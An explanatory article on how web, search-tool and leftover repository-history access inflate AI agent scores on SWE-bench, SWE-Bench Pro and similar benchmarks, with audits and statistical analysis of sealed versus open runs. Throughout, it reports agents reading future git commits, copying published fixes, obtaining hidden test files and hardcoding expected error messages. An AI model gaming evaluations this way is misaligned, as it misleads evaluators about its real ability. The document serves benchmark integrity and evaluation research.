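# Internet and tool access rules and the comparability of AI agent benchmark scores

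## What does an agent's benchmark score depend on besides the model?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for marking the results, which AI developers use to compare models. When a model only writes text, it answers questions and a grader marks the answers. An AI agent is a language model that can also act. It reads the task, takes a step such as opening a file, running a program or searching the web, looks at the result, and takes another step, until it hands in its work. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describe this as tool use "in a multi-turn feedback loop". An agent's score depends partly on what it can reach during that loop. The same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark depending on whether it could search the web or read the later history of the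 code it was repairing, yet leaderboards often list such scores in one column.

### What goes into a score

An agent's benchmark score also depends on its harness, often called a scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, carries out the actions it requests and collects its answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. Changing the harness can change the score substantially. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 programming tasks, with an early harness built around file retrieval, and 28.3% with the best one. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) got 33% from DeepSeek's R1-0528 model with their own tools, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6%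 with a different harness.

The agent usually works in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that holds the files and programs needed for one task. The model itself normally runs on its provider's servers, and the harness passes commands and results between the model and the sandbox. When the agent finishes, a grader scores the outcome. For code, the grader is normally a set of automatic tests. For a short factual answer, it may be a second language model that compares the answer with a reference.

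For N tasks, the score is an average:

S(M, H, A) = (1/N) · Σ gᵢ(yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is what the agent submits for task i when model M runs in harness H under access conditions A, and gᵢ is the grade, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The access conditions are everything the agent could reach during the run: the network, search tools, repository history, other files and code execution. A difference between two scores can be attributed entirely to the models only if H, A, the tasks and the graders are the same. Even then, chance affects the difference, because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next.

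Some differences in test setup barely affect scores. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines, and it estimates the effect on one model's score at 0.1 percentage points. Harness differences have larger effects, which is why the SWE-bench maintainers keep a separate leaderboard, Bash Only, where every model uses the same minimal harness. To isolate the effect of access rules, an evaluator needs paired runs that use the same model, harness and tasks and differ only in those rules.

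### Five ways to reach an answer

The most obvious way for outside information to reach an agent is a network connection from the sandbox. Evaluators often have a legitimate reason to leave it open, because the agent has to download the packages that a software project depends on. CAISI left it open when running SWE-bench Verified, then found in its logs that a model had read newer versions of the code it had to fix.

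Model providers often run search tools on their own servers. These searches don't pass through the sandbox, so an agent can still search the web after an evaluator cuts off the sandbox's internet access. The evaluator can then restrict searches only through the settings the provider offers. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) mainly tested agents from the search company Perplexity because its interface let them block sites, allow only chosen sites, or exclude pages dated after a cutoff. Other providers' public interfaces had too few filters for the same experiments. Even Perplexity's date filter relies on the dates attached to indexed pages, so it can fail to exclude undated pages.

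Even without network access, an agent may find a task's solution in the repository's history. Version-control software stores a project's past changes in its repository alongside the current files. If an evaluator copies a project today and sets its files back to their state before a 2019 bug fix, the stored history may still run to the present and contain the reference fix, the code change the project's developers used to solve the problem. Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the original bug report. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a stricter version at the coding-tool company Cursor, which gives the agent a repository with a single entry in its history and restores the real history only for grading.

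A score can also depend on other files left in the sandbox. CAISI discovered that agents had found a solution to one task of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, in a configuration file that someone had accidentally left readable. Evaluators also often install a project's dependencies in advance so that tests can run without downloads. That is good practice, but a package cache that included a later release of the project itself would also contain the fix. A leftover file can help even if it doesn't contain the answer. In a case that Jain reports, the sandbox included a newer copy of the program with the bug already fixed. The agent could not reproduce the bug, inferred that somebody had solved it, and started searching for the fix.

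Code execution differs from the other four in that it holds no information itself but gives the agent a way to reach the rest. An agent that can run programs on a connected machine can fetch web pages even if the harness offers no search tool, and CAISI caught agents finding published solutions to Cybench challenges this way. The label "no search tool" is therefore weak evidence that the agent had no web access. If the network is closed and the sandbox is clean, running code adds only calculation and testing, which is why most coding tasks allow it.

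These channels overlap, so an agent may still find the fix through one when another is closed. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* hides the old history and blocks five GitHub addresses, but warns that these measures may not be comprehensive. The rest of the web stays open, including any page that carries a copy of the fix. Cursor's setup instead uses an allow-list that lets the agent reach only package registries. But registries distribute new releases of the projects in the benchmark, and CAISI saw a model install the latest release of a library and read its source code. Unless the registry serves only versions older than the fix, an agent may still be able to get the fix this way.

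### Leakage during the test and contamination before it

Researchers worried about training contamination, where test questions or answers are in the model's training data, long before models could browse. Run-time leakage is a different problem, where the agent finds the answer while taking the test. Han and colleagues call it search-time contamination, as do Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. CAISI calls it solution contamination, and Jain calls it runtime contamination.

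The names differ slightly in scope. Han and colleagues define theirs as clues that reach the agent "by virtue of being derived from the evaluation set itself". That includes a copy of a test on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, but not a bug fix on a project's own page, because the test was derived from the fix. CAISI's definition includes both, since it counts any information beyond what the evaluator intended and what the realistic setting would offer. The broader definition is better for coding benchmarks.

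Wang and colleagues also grade leaks by severity. In the mildest case, a search returns only pages that point to the benchmark. In the next, the agent retrieves the wording of the question or the document its author based it on, but not the answer. In the worst, the agent retrieves the question and answer together. The middle grade is debatable because a good researcher would track down the original article behind a question. Whether that counts as a leak depends on what the evaluator meant to test.

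Using tasks newer than the model rules out training contamination but does not prevent run-time leakage. For example, a model's training data might end in January. In March, someone reports a bug in a public project and a developer fixes it. In April, a benchmark author turns the bug and its fix into a task, and in May an evaluator runs the test. The model cannot have memorised the fix, but an agent with web access could find it, because it has been online for two months. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a continual supply of new tasks to address training contamination, and the idea is sound for that purpose. The first models it tested could not look anything up; a retrieval program chose some files and the researchers put those into the prompt.

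Blocking network access does not remove what a model memorized in training. The audit in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) does not infer what was in a model's training data, so its clean runs still include any effect of memorization. Half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier, and Brand and Denain rate the benchmark's risk of training contamination as high. Scores on those older tasks may therefore reflect memorization even when the agent has no network access.

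### How the main benchmarks set and grade their tasks

SWE-bench consists of 2,294 tasks from 12 public Python projects. Jimenez and colleagues built each task from a real issue (a bug report or feature request) and the code change that resolved it. The agent gets the issue text and the code from before the change, and must write its own change. The grader then runs tests that the agent does not see. Some of them failed before the reference fix and must now pass, while others already passed and must still pass. The agent is implicitly in the position of a maintainer working on an open issue, so it should not be able to find an existing solution.

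SWE-bench Verified keeps that format. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, and kept 500. It became the standard coding test for agents, but OpenAI has since dropped it, for reasons given in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed". Kabir's SWE-bench Multilingual applies the same protocol to 300 tasks from 42 projects in nine programming languages. Both versions share the original's assumption about access and, because the solutions are public, its weakness.

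Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, report larger tasks, with reference fixes averaging 107 lines across about four files, and they add written requirements so that the hidden tests are fair. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 276 come from the private code of start-ups, and 858 are held in reserve. The designers call the benchmark contamination-resistant because private code is inaccessible and the public projects carry copyleft licences, whose sharing obligations discourage companies from training on them. These licences do not stop an agent from opening a project's public page during the test. An agent cannot find the private code on the web, but the history inside the sandbox still needs cleaning.

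Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 academic questions in over a hundred subjects. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest need a short exact answer, which a language model (o3-mini in the original setup) compares with the reference. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, required questions to be "non-searchable" and admitted only those that defeated leading models of the time. Their evaluation setup describes a prompt and a response, with no tools. The design therefore depends on models having no access to outside sources, or at least on those sources not helping. Sources can begin to help as soon as someone posts a question online with its answer, and the organisers published all 2,500 questions while keeping a further set private.

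BrowseComp tests how well an agent finds information on the open web. Its 1,266 questions ask for short facts that are hard to find and easy to check. According to *LakeQA* (2026), the question writers started from a known fact and added conditions until only that fact satisfied them all. They checked that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer, and made a question harder if another person could solve it within ten minutes. A model usually judges whether the agent's answer matches the reference. The design assumes that the open web does not contain the answer key, but the web changes. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) notes that an outside system controls which pages exist and how they rank, and that the questions and answers increasingly appear in papers and logs. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195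 documents for 830 of the questions, so that every agent searches the same material.

### One model, three scores

In this example with invented numbers, one agent runs three times on a benchmark of 100 bugs from public projects, all with known fixes. The model, harness, tasks and grader stay the same. For simplicity, the example assumes that chance doesn't affect the scores.

| Access conditions | Bugs fixed | Question that the score answers |
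|---|---|---|
| Sealed run: later history removed, network closed except for old package versions | 55 | How many bugs can the agent fix from the report and the code alone? |
| Web open with a blocklist: later history removed, every page with a reference fix blocked | 61 | How many can it fix with manuals and forums to hand, but no existing solution? |
| Open run: whole web and later history available | 80 | How many working fixes can it deliver by any route, copying included? |

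All three scores are correct. The 61 is most relevant to a firm that wants an agent to fix new bugs in its own software, because its programmers can read manuals but nobody has written the fix yet. The 55 comes from a test with stricter conditions than that job involves. The 80 would suit someone who maintains an old version of a public program and wants known fixes carried over to it, because the job is to find those fixes.

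Now suppose that a transcript audit, a review of the record of the agent's actions, finds that the agent looked up the reference fix in 38 of the 80 successes. The blocklist run shows that it can fix 19 of those 38 bugs without the answer, so looking up the fix added 19 points to the score. Subtracting all 38 successes, which would leave 42, would make that effect look twice as large as it is.

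## How do agents find existing fixes on SWE-bench and its successors?

SWE-bench and the benchmarks modelled on it can only use bugs that someone has already fixed, because they grade solutions with the developers' own tests for the fix. Every task therefore has an existing answer, which for public projects is usually online in several places.

The reference fix appears in the project's later history, in every later release of the package, and on the page on GitHub or a similar site where the developers discussed and accepted the change. The benchmark's dataset also includes the fix and its tests, so anyone who republishes the dataset publishes the answers. Jain describes an agent that found such a copy online, with the hidden tests and the reference fix on the page. Another agent obtained the hidden test files and wrote the error message they checked for into its code.

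### The history leak in SWE-bench Verified

The project history inside the sandbox was the first of these sources to cause a public dispute. SWE-bench's build scripts download a project's complete repository, reset the files to the commit (a saved state of the project) from just before the fix, and delete the link to the online original.

Resetting a repository to an older commit leaves the later commits on the disk. Git, the version-control program that these projects use, stores each commit and uses branches and tags as names that point to commits. A reset only moves one of these names. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that the later commits stay until a clean-up removes them, and that by default the clean-up keeps recent commits and any still listed in Git's own log. The fix is even easier to reach if the developers tagged a release after it, because the tag still points to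 code that contains the fix.

Before anyone had reported an agent doing this, Epoch AI warned in a post about packaging the SWE-bench environments that a model might reach later repository history through tags or leftover commits. It thought this was unlikely to matter yet but could with future models. It left the history in its published images (the stored copies of each task's environment) so that they would match the official ones exactly.

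In September 2025, Jacob Kahn reported in issue 465 on SWE-bench's public issue tracker that agents were reading future commits. In one run on pytest, a Python testing tool, the model identified that later versions had already fixed the bug and set out to apply the same fix. The maintainers replied that the leak was an ordinary bug in their code for hiding future commits, which they had wrongly believed was sufficient. They added that only recent models had begun to exploit it, possibly because of their training, and that it affected a tiny fraction of runs.

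Nobody had good evidence for that last claim at the time. The people who raised the issue had made only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check existing transcripts. The maintainers acted quickly on the leak. According to Jain, they removed later history from the images in pull request 471 and did further clean-up in early 2026 in pull request 533.

### The same leak in newer benchmarks

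Benchmarks that had borrowed SWE-bench's method still exposed fixes after SWE-bench itself was corrected. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of agent harnesses, reports that the SWE-bench Multilingual environments in its early runs still contained later repository history, including the reference fixes. The code that built the environments removed this history only from Python projects, and SWE-bench Multilingual consists of projects in other languages. For those, it removed the link to the online repository but left the local history intact. Some task descriptions also contained the number of the relevant pull request, which agents could use to find the fix.

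SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI encouraged others to switch to when it gave up on SWE-bench Verified, had the same problem. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) cites two reports of future commits in SWE-Bench Pro's environments, both from the benchmark's issue tracker. Joe Needham filed issue 7 in 2025, within months of the benchmark's release, and Connor Adams was still documenting the exploit in issue 93 in 2026. OpenAI notes that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models surely account for much of that, but some of the rise may have come from agents reading existing fixes.

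Datacurve, the company behind a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, audited SWE-Bench Pro runs and judged that Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had passed by reading the leaked answer in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed, according to VentureBeat. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) gives a lower figure for Opus 4.6, which opened the commit with the reference fix on 4.67% of tasks. The two figures probably measure different things, since the lower one includes only runs that displayed that exact commit and Datacurve's covers a selection of runs in another setup.

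In the other study, GPT-5.4 viewed commits in this way on 5.33% of tasks, slightly more often than Opus 4.6. This doesn't support VentureBeat's claim that most models ignore the history and that Claude is the exception. An agent may come across the fix while reading a project's history for ordinary reasons, as programmers do, so a count of views doesn't show that the agent was looking for the answer.

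Gui reports the same exploit on SWE-Bench Pro, Multi-SWE-bench (a separate set of bug-fixing tasks in several languages) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), citing issue 93 and a 2026 post by the AI company Poolside, *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. Gui also cites cases where agents looked up solutions on the web. The shared exploit would be expected if benchmark builders copied a common setup method, since resetting a full repository leaves the later history in place unless someone deliberately removes it.

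### CAISI's review of its own transcripts

In November 2025, two months after issue 465, CAISI published a more systematic check. Its staff went back through transcripts from evaluations they had run for other purposes. Three reviewer models rated each transcript from 1 to 10 for confidence that particular kinds of cheating had occurred (CAISI, 2025). CAISI reported detections with an average rating of at least 5, and people confirmed every case of successful cheating.

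The SWE-bench Verified transcripts came from the runs with an open network and covered 498 tasks, each attempted once by each model. CAISI found two solutions that drew on newer code, both by OpenAI's o3. In one transcript, o3 downloaded the current version of the function it was supposed to repair. CAISI found no such solutions by Anthropic's Opus 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini, or DeepSeek's R1-0528.

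CAISI also searched for the behaviour in issue 465. Opus 4 had viewed later commits in some runs, but CAISI found no case where the model viewed the reference fix for the bug it was working on. In the closest case, Opus 4 searched the project's history for a string of digits connected with the task's tests and found a later commit that changed the related test code.

Hamin and Edelman report that 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified transcripts contain successful solutions taken from newer code. They call this a lower bound, since human review could remove the tool's false alarms but not find the cases it missed. Still, the tool would have had to miss almost every case for the true rate to be close to what later audits report. The maintainers' phrase "tiny fraction" therefore looks about right for 2025 models, at least in CAISI's setup.

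On Cybench, CAISI found that three of GPT-5's solutions and one of o3's came from answers or walkthroughs online. These four are 0.3% of the Cybench transcripts, which is again a lower bound on the true rate.

CAISI also saw o3 fail at a workaround on SWE-bench Verified. The model sometimes installed a newer version of the library it was repairing and tried to make the tests run against that copy, but this never worked. CAISI thought models tried to solve tasks in unintended ways much more often than they succeeded. A low success rate in 2025 was therefore weak evidence that later models would also fail.

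### Cursor's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In June 2026, Cursor published an audit of 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro at the model's maximum effort setting. In 57% of the runs, the agent found the accepted change or the repaired source file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the commit history in the sandbox for the bug fix and extracted it. The auditor judged that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs.

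The first two percentages are shares of all 731 runs, including failures, so their sum isn't directly comparable to the 63%. They do show that the web mattered much more than the history, so an evaluator who patched the history leak but left the network open would have missed the larger source of existing fixes.

The auditor was an AI agent. It received the task description and the full transcript of each run, and classified whether the agent being tested had retrieved the known answer. Cursor did not tell it whether the run had passed, which was sensible because an auditor that knew the result might have suspected successful runs more readily than failed ones.

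Transcripts are limited evidence, though, because they may show no lookup when a model writes out a fix it memorized in training. Jain reports neither an error rate for the auditor nor a comparison with human reviewers, so it is hard to say how the auditor handled borderline cases, such as an agent that read the project's page for background and then wrote similar code.

Cursor sells a coding agent and trains its own model, Composer, which competes with Opus. Its post also recommends benchmarks built on private code and names the company's own CursorBench as an example, so Cursor has a commercial interest in the post's conclusions. It is somewhat reassuring that the post also includes an unfavorable result for Cursor's own model. Composer 2.5 lost more points than any other model when the company sealed the history and restricted the web on SWE-Bench Pro.

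A second audit makes shares of this size more plausible. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, an NVIDIA study, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models on SWE-bench Multilingual after purging later history from the sandboxes. When the models had open network access and an ordinary prompt, the judges marked 36% to 72% of all runs as solved with the help of a shortcut. Dividing by each model's pass rate gives 44% of successful runs for DeepSeek's model, 73% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 80% for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Cursor's 63% falls within that range.

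One weakness of these judges is that they were the same three models whose runs were under review, voting by majority. On a sample of the Qwen transcripts, human annotators agreed with them in 87.8% of cases about whether the agent had attempted a shortcut and in 82.3% about whether it had succeeded. Ludwig and colleagues also counted code that a model reconstructed from memory as a shortcut, so their definition covers more than run-time leakage. Even with the network off and the history removed, the judges recorded successful shortcuts in 24% to 34% of runs, and memory probably explains most of those.

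### Looking up an answer and needing it

Neither audit measures how many points the agents gained. On SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied reference fixes verbatim from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, about two-thirds, and failed the other 114. This split is approximate, because some of the failures may have been bad luck on the second attempt and some of the 237 successes may have relied on another source. But the result is a good reason not to read Cursor's 63% as the share of the score that is false.

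Gui tested models on 20 tasks from three large projects (Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM), with the network blocked and all later history removed. The models typically began by working on the bug and searched for an existing fix when they got stuck. They looked first for later branches, then for deleted commits in Git's storage, and finally across the whole disk for a newer copy of the source code. More models tended to search when the task was harder. Gui attributes the searching to training environments that leaked their answers, so that finding a fix earned the same reward as writing one. This is plausible, but Gui observed only trained models and did not test how they learned to search.

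In the same experiment, Opus 4.8 made no attempt to recover an answer on any of the 20 tasks, apart from inspecting installed packages on one build problem where that was a normal part of the work. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the behaviour that users reported in 2025. The result is hard to reconcile with Cursor's audit, in which the same model looked up the fix online in more than half its runs.

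Both results can be true because the setups differed. Gui's agents could only read the code and propose a plan, while Cursor's had to submit a working change and had live web access. Jain also notes that attempts became more frequent when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. Given these differences, a rate measured in one setup is poor evidence about the rate in another.

Newer models don't necessarily look up existing fixes more often. Dan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5, with open network access, contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs (5%) and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is loose because they used a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, but a drop from 57% to 5% is hard to reconcile with a steady upward trend. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews a wider set of studies and finds mixed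 results on whether more capable models cheat more.

### One benchmark name, several leak states

When a maintainer repairs an environment, evaluators who have stored a copy keep the old one until they replace it. Jain acknowledges that Cursor's images predated the clean-up of SWE-bench's history, so in June 2026 the company was publishing results from environments with a leak that the maintainers had started to patch the previous year. However, the 9% figure for history searches comes from SWE-Bench Pro, while the two repairs that Jain cites belong to SWE-bench. SWE-Bench Pro has its own environments and its own reports of the leak, so downloading the latest SWE-bench images would not by itself have fixed the SWE-Bench Pro environments.

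Evaluators have also modified benchmarks themselves to keep agents from finding existing fixes. The version of SWE-Bench Pro distributed on Harbor, *cais/swebenchpro*, isolates the repository's later history and blocks GitHub. A score from that version and a score from Cursor's standard runs could both be labeled "SWE-Bench Pro", even though the agents worked under very different conditions.

| Benchmark | Evaluation | Later history in the sandbox | Network during the run |
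|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | CAISI, 2025 transcripts | Visible in some runs | Open |
| SWE-bench Verified | Epoch AI | Removed | Closed |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Ludwig and colleagues | Removed | Open in some runs, closed in others |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Jain, standard runs | Present | Open |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Harbor package | Isolated | GitHub blocked |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Dan and colleagues, main results | Removed | Closed except for the connection to the model |

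Even an image's version number may not be enough to determine what an agent could reach. Epoch AI built its SWE-bench images from version 2.1.0, which predates the repair, and the stored copies still contain the later history. Its own runs avoid the leak only because it deletes that history each time it starts a sandbox. Anyone who downloads the same images and skips that step will still have the leak.

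## How much do open access and leftover history change coding scores and rankings?

Cursor followed its audit with paired runs. In the standard runs, agents could reach the public web and each project's later history. In the sealed runs, Cursor removed the history and limited the network to package registries. Jain reports that on SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

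No single correction would fix the open scores. Subtracting 14 points would be about right for Opus 4.8, too little for Composer and far too much for Opus 4.6. Sealing also widened Opus 4.8's lead over Composer from 12.4 points to 19.0.

Cursor blocked the web and the leftover history at the same time, so these runs don't show how much each affected the scores. Blocking the web also removed the manuals and forum posts that programmers normally use. Cursor did not test leaving the web open and blocking only the fixes, so some of Opus 4.8's 14.1-point drop may have come from losing this legitimate material.

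### What sealing does to a ranking

Cursor published a fuller table for SWE-bench Multilingual, covering 18 combinations of model and effort setting (which controls how much the model reasons). These are the main rows, with each combination's rank among the 18 before and after sealing.

| Model and effort | Standard run (%) | Sealed run (%) | Drop (points) | Rank, standard → sealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
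| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 | 1 → 1 |
| Opus 4.8 (xhigh) | 88.86 | 80.67 | 8.2 | 2 → 2 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.3 | 3 → 3 |
| Opus 4.8 (low) | 79.51 | 74.36 | 5.2 | 8 → 14 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 | 9 → 18 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 | 10 → 11 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 | 11 → 13 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 | 15 → 8 |
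| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 75.30 | 74.20 | 1.1 | 18 → 15 |

Opus 4.8 stays first, but at max effort its lead over Opus 4.6 shrinks from 14.8 points on the standard scores to 6.0 on the sealed scores. Opus 4.6's score hardly changes, but its rank rises from 15th to 8th because the scores of the models around it fall.

Composer starts 0.15 points above GPT-5.4 (xhigh) and ends 3.6 points below it. In the full table it drops from ninth place to last.

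The standard scores also exaggerate the benefit of extra effort. Raising Opus 4.8 from low to max effort adds 11.7 points in the standard runs but 7.7 in the sealed ones. Its sealed scores are 3.8 to 5.2 points lower than its standard scores at the three lower effort settings, and 8.2 and 9.1 points lower at the top two. One plausible reason is that longer runs give the agent more chances to get stuck and go looking for the fix.

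### Which changes are larger than chance

For a pass rate p on n tasks, the standard error of a score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 82% on 300 tasks has a standard error of 2.2 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±4.3. For the difference between two separate samples, the squared errors add. Jain gives no task count for SWE-bench Multilingual, so the figures here assume the full 300. (91.16% of 300 is 273.5 tasks, so Cursor probably averaged several attempts, which would make the true margins somewhat smaller.)

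| Benchmark | Model | Drop (points) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, 731 tasks | Opus 4.8 (max) | 14.1 | ±4.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, 731 tasks | Composer 2.5 | 20.7 | ±4.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, 300 tasks | Opus 4.8 (max) | 9.1 | ±5.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, 300 tasks | Opus 4.8 (xhigh) | 8.2 | ±5.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, 300 tasks | Composer 2.5 | 7.5 | ±6.9 |

These five drops exceed their margins. The other 15 on SWE-bench Multilingual do not.

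That test is too strict because the standard and sealed runs used the same tasks, so only tasks whose result changes between runs contribute to the difference. If a share f of the n tasks change result, the margin is roughly 1.96 · √(f/n). Cursor published totals but not task-by-task results, so f has to be estimated from other data.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured run-to-run variation by repeating unchanged runs on most of SWE-bench Verified. Between 6% and 13% of tasks switched between pass and fail, depending on the model. On 300 tasks, that implies a margin of error between 2.8 and 4.1 points. Of Cursor's 18 score drops, 13 exceed 2.8 points and six exceed 4.1. Opus 4.6's drops, 0.3 points at max effort and 0.9 at high, are well below both thresholds.

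All 18 scores fell, which would rarely happen by chance. But they come from only six models on one set of tasks, so they are much weaker evidence than 18 independent experiments.

The changes in ranking are less certain than the largest drops. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by 8.9 points, slightly more than the ±8.7 margin for four separate samples. The remaining 6.0-point lead is slightly smaller than its margin of ±6.5. Composer's 3.6-point deficit to GPT-5.4 is only half its margin, so the swap between those two could easily be due to chance. The table does establish that Composer lost a substantial part of its score, which is reason enough not to rank it on the standard run.

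### Why 63% retrieved answers cost only 14 points

Cursor's auditor found a retrieved fix in 63% of Opus 4.8's successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro, but the score fell by only 14.1 points from 87.1, or about 16%. These two figures can be used to estimate how many of the copied tasks the agent could also solve by itself.

If sealing affects only the tasks with retrieved answers, then

points lost = S · r · (1 − h)

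Here S is the open score, r is the share of successes with a retrieved answer, and h is the share of those tasks that the agent can also solve when sealed. For Opus 4.8, S · r is 87.1 × 0.63, or 54.9 points. Sealing the run removed 14.1 of those points, so the agent could solve about 74% of the tasks (h) without retrieving the answer. Discarding every retrieved success would have left a score of 32%, less than half its sealed score.

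The GitHub-blocking check by Dan and colleagues gives a similar result. Of the 351 tasks with copied fixes, 237 held up, so h is 68%. The other 114 are 15.6% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, a loss close to Cursor's 14.1 points. The check blocked only GitHub, so the agent could still read documentation elsewhere, which makes it less likely that lost documentation explains most of Cursor's drop.

Counting changes in both directions helps show how many such failures are due to chance. Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which 186 of one model's passes became failures when leakage was blocked, and 15 failures became passes. Chance alone should produce similar numbers each way, so it probably accounts for only a small part of the 186. If the comparison covered all 731 tasks, the net loss was 23 percentage points, well above the other two estimates.

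Models can also recall memorized fixes when access is blocked. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the problem text for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. Dan and colleagues list memorization as a limitation of their sealed runs, since the public fixes are older than the models. Some tasks may therefore have "held up" because the model remembered the answer. Opus 4.8's score of 73.0% without lookups could still be higher than it would get on bugs it had never seen.

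### The effect of leftover history alone

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, by researchers at Amazon's cloud company AWS, measures the effect of leftover history separately from that of web access, which Cursor's runs combined. AWS turned the network off in both sets of SWE-Bench Pro runs and changed only whether the sandbox contained the project's later history. Some of the results are below.

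| Model | Later history present (%) | Later history removed (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75 | 43.39 | 14.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 57.45 | 50.58 | 6.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67 | 50.01 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90 | 56.58 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.57 | 57.45 | 1.1 |
| Opus 4.5 | 54.58 | 53.70 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00 | 54.50 | −0.5 |

AWS ran each model five times on all 731 tasks. The scores have margins of error of about ±1.6 points, so the difference between two scores has a margin of about ±2.3 points. Only the four largest drops exceed that. The study's introduction reports inflation of up to 6.9 points, but that figure excludes Qwen3-Coder Next, whose score fell by twice as much.

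Most models scored about the same with and without the history, so the ranking changed because the few that had used it scored lower once it was removed. Among the 13 proprietary models, Opus 4.6 fell from third to eighth, going from 2.9 points ahead of its predecessor, Opus 4.5, to 3.1 points behind. Qwen3-Coder Next had matched Opus 4.6 when the history was present. After the removal, it trailed Opus 4.6 by 7 points and scored within a point of the 44.3% its developer had published.

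### Did Opus 4.6 rely on the history?

The 6.9-point drop for Opus 4.6 conflicts with Cursor's result for the same model on the same benchmark, where removing the history and blocking web access together lowered its score by less than a point. In a third test, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, Datacurve ran each model three times on each of 30 random tasks and had a language model judge the runs, about 90 per model.

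According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each copied a fix from the history in more than 12% of their runs, and those runs made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's.

Datacurve's own account uses the same two percentages differently. In the conference talk *DeepSWE*, Shi (2026) said that Opus 4.6 attempted to recover the fix from the history 25% of the time and Opus 4.7 18% of the time. The talk put Gemini models at about 1% and reported no cases for GPT models. Shi gave no denominators, but VentureBeat's version fits the numbers better. If 12% of all runs were 25% of the passes, Opus 4.6 must have passed about half its runs, which is close to the 53.4% score Anthropic published for the model. The 25% is therefore probably a share of passes, and shouldn't be quoted as the share of all runs in which the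 model read the history.

The sample is also small. Twelve percent of 90 is 11 runs, which gives a 95% interval from about 7% to 21%. The real uncertainty is larger because the runs cover only 30 different tasks.

If Opus 4.6 would have solved between two-thirds and three-quarters of those tasks without copying the fix, as assumed above, copying in 12% of runs would add only 3 or 4 points to its score. Cursor could have missed an effect of that size. Liu and Han calculate that one pair of runs on 447 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.2 points. That scales to about 4 points on 731 tasks, so a pair of runs would often miss a true effect of 3 points.

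Chance is a weaker explanation for the conflict with AWS, because AWS measured a larger drop and averaged five runs. Cursor's harness or prompt may have made Opus 4.6 less likely to read the history. Jain does not report how often the model looked up fixes, so this is a guess.

Datacurve and AWS make a good case that Opus 4.6 benefited from the leftover history in at least some setups. This weakens Jain's conclusion that newer models retrieve fixes far more often than older ones, which depends heavily on the tiny drops for Opus 4.6. The trend may still hold within Cursor's own harness.

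### Why the effect differs between setups

The same leak can inflate different agents' scores by very different amounts. *GameLogicBench (2026)*, which tests agents on game code, compared open-network and sealed runs of five configurations on tasks drawn from public repositories. With the network open, four of the five retrieved the original source code, and all four scored higher than in their sealed runs.

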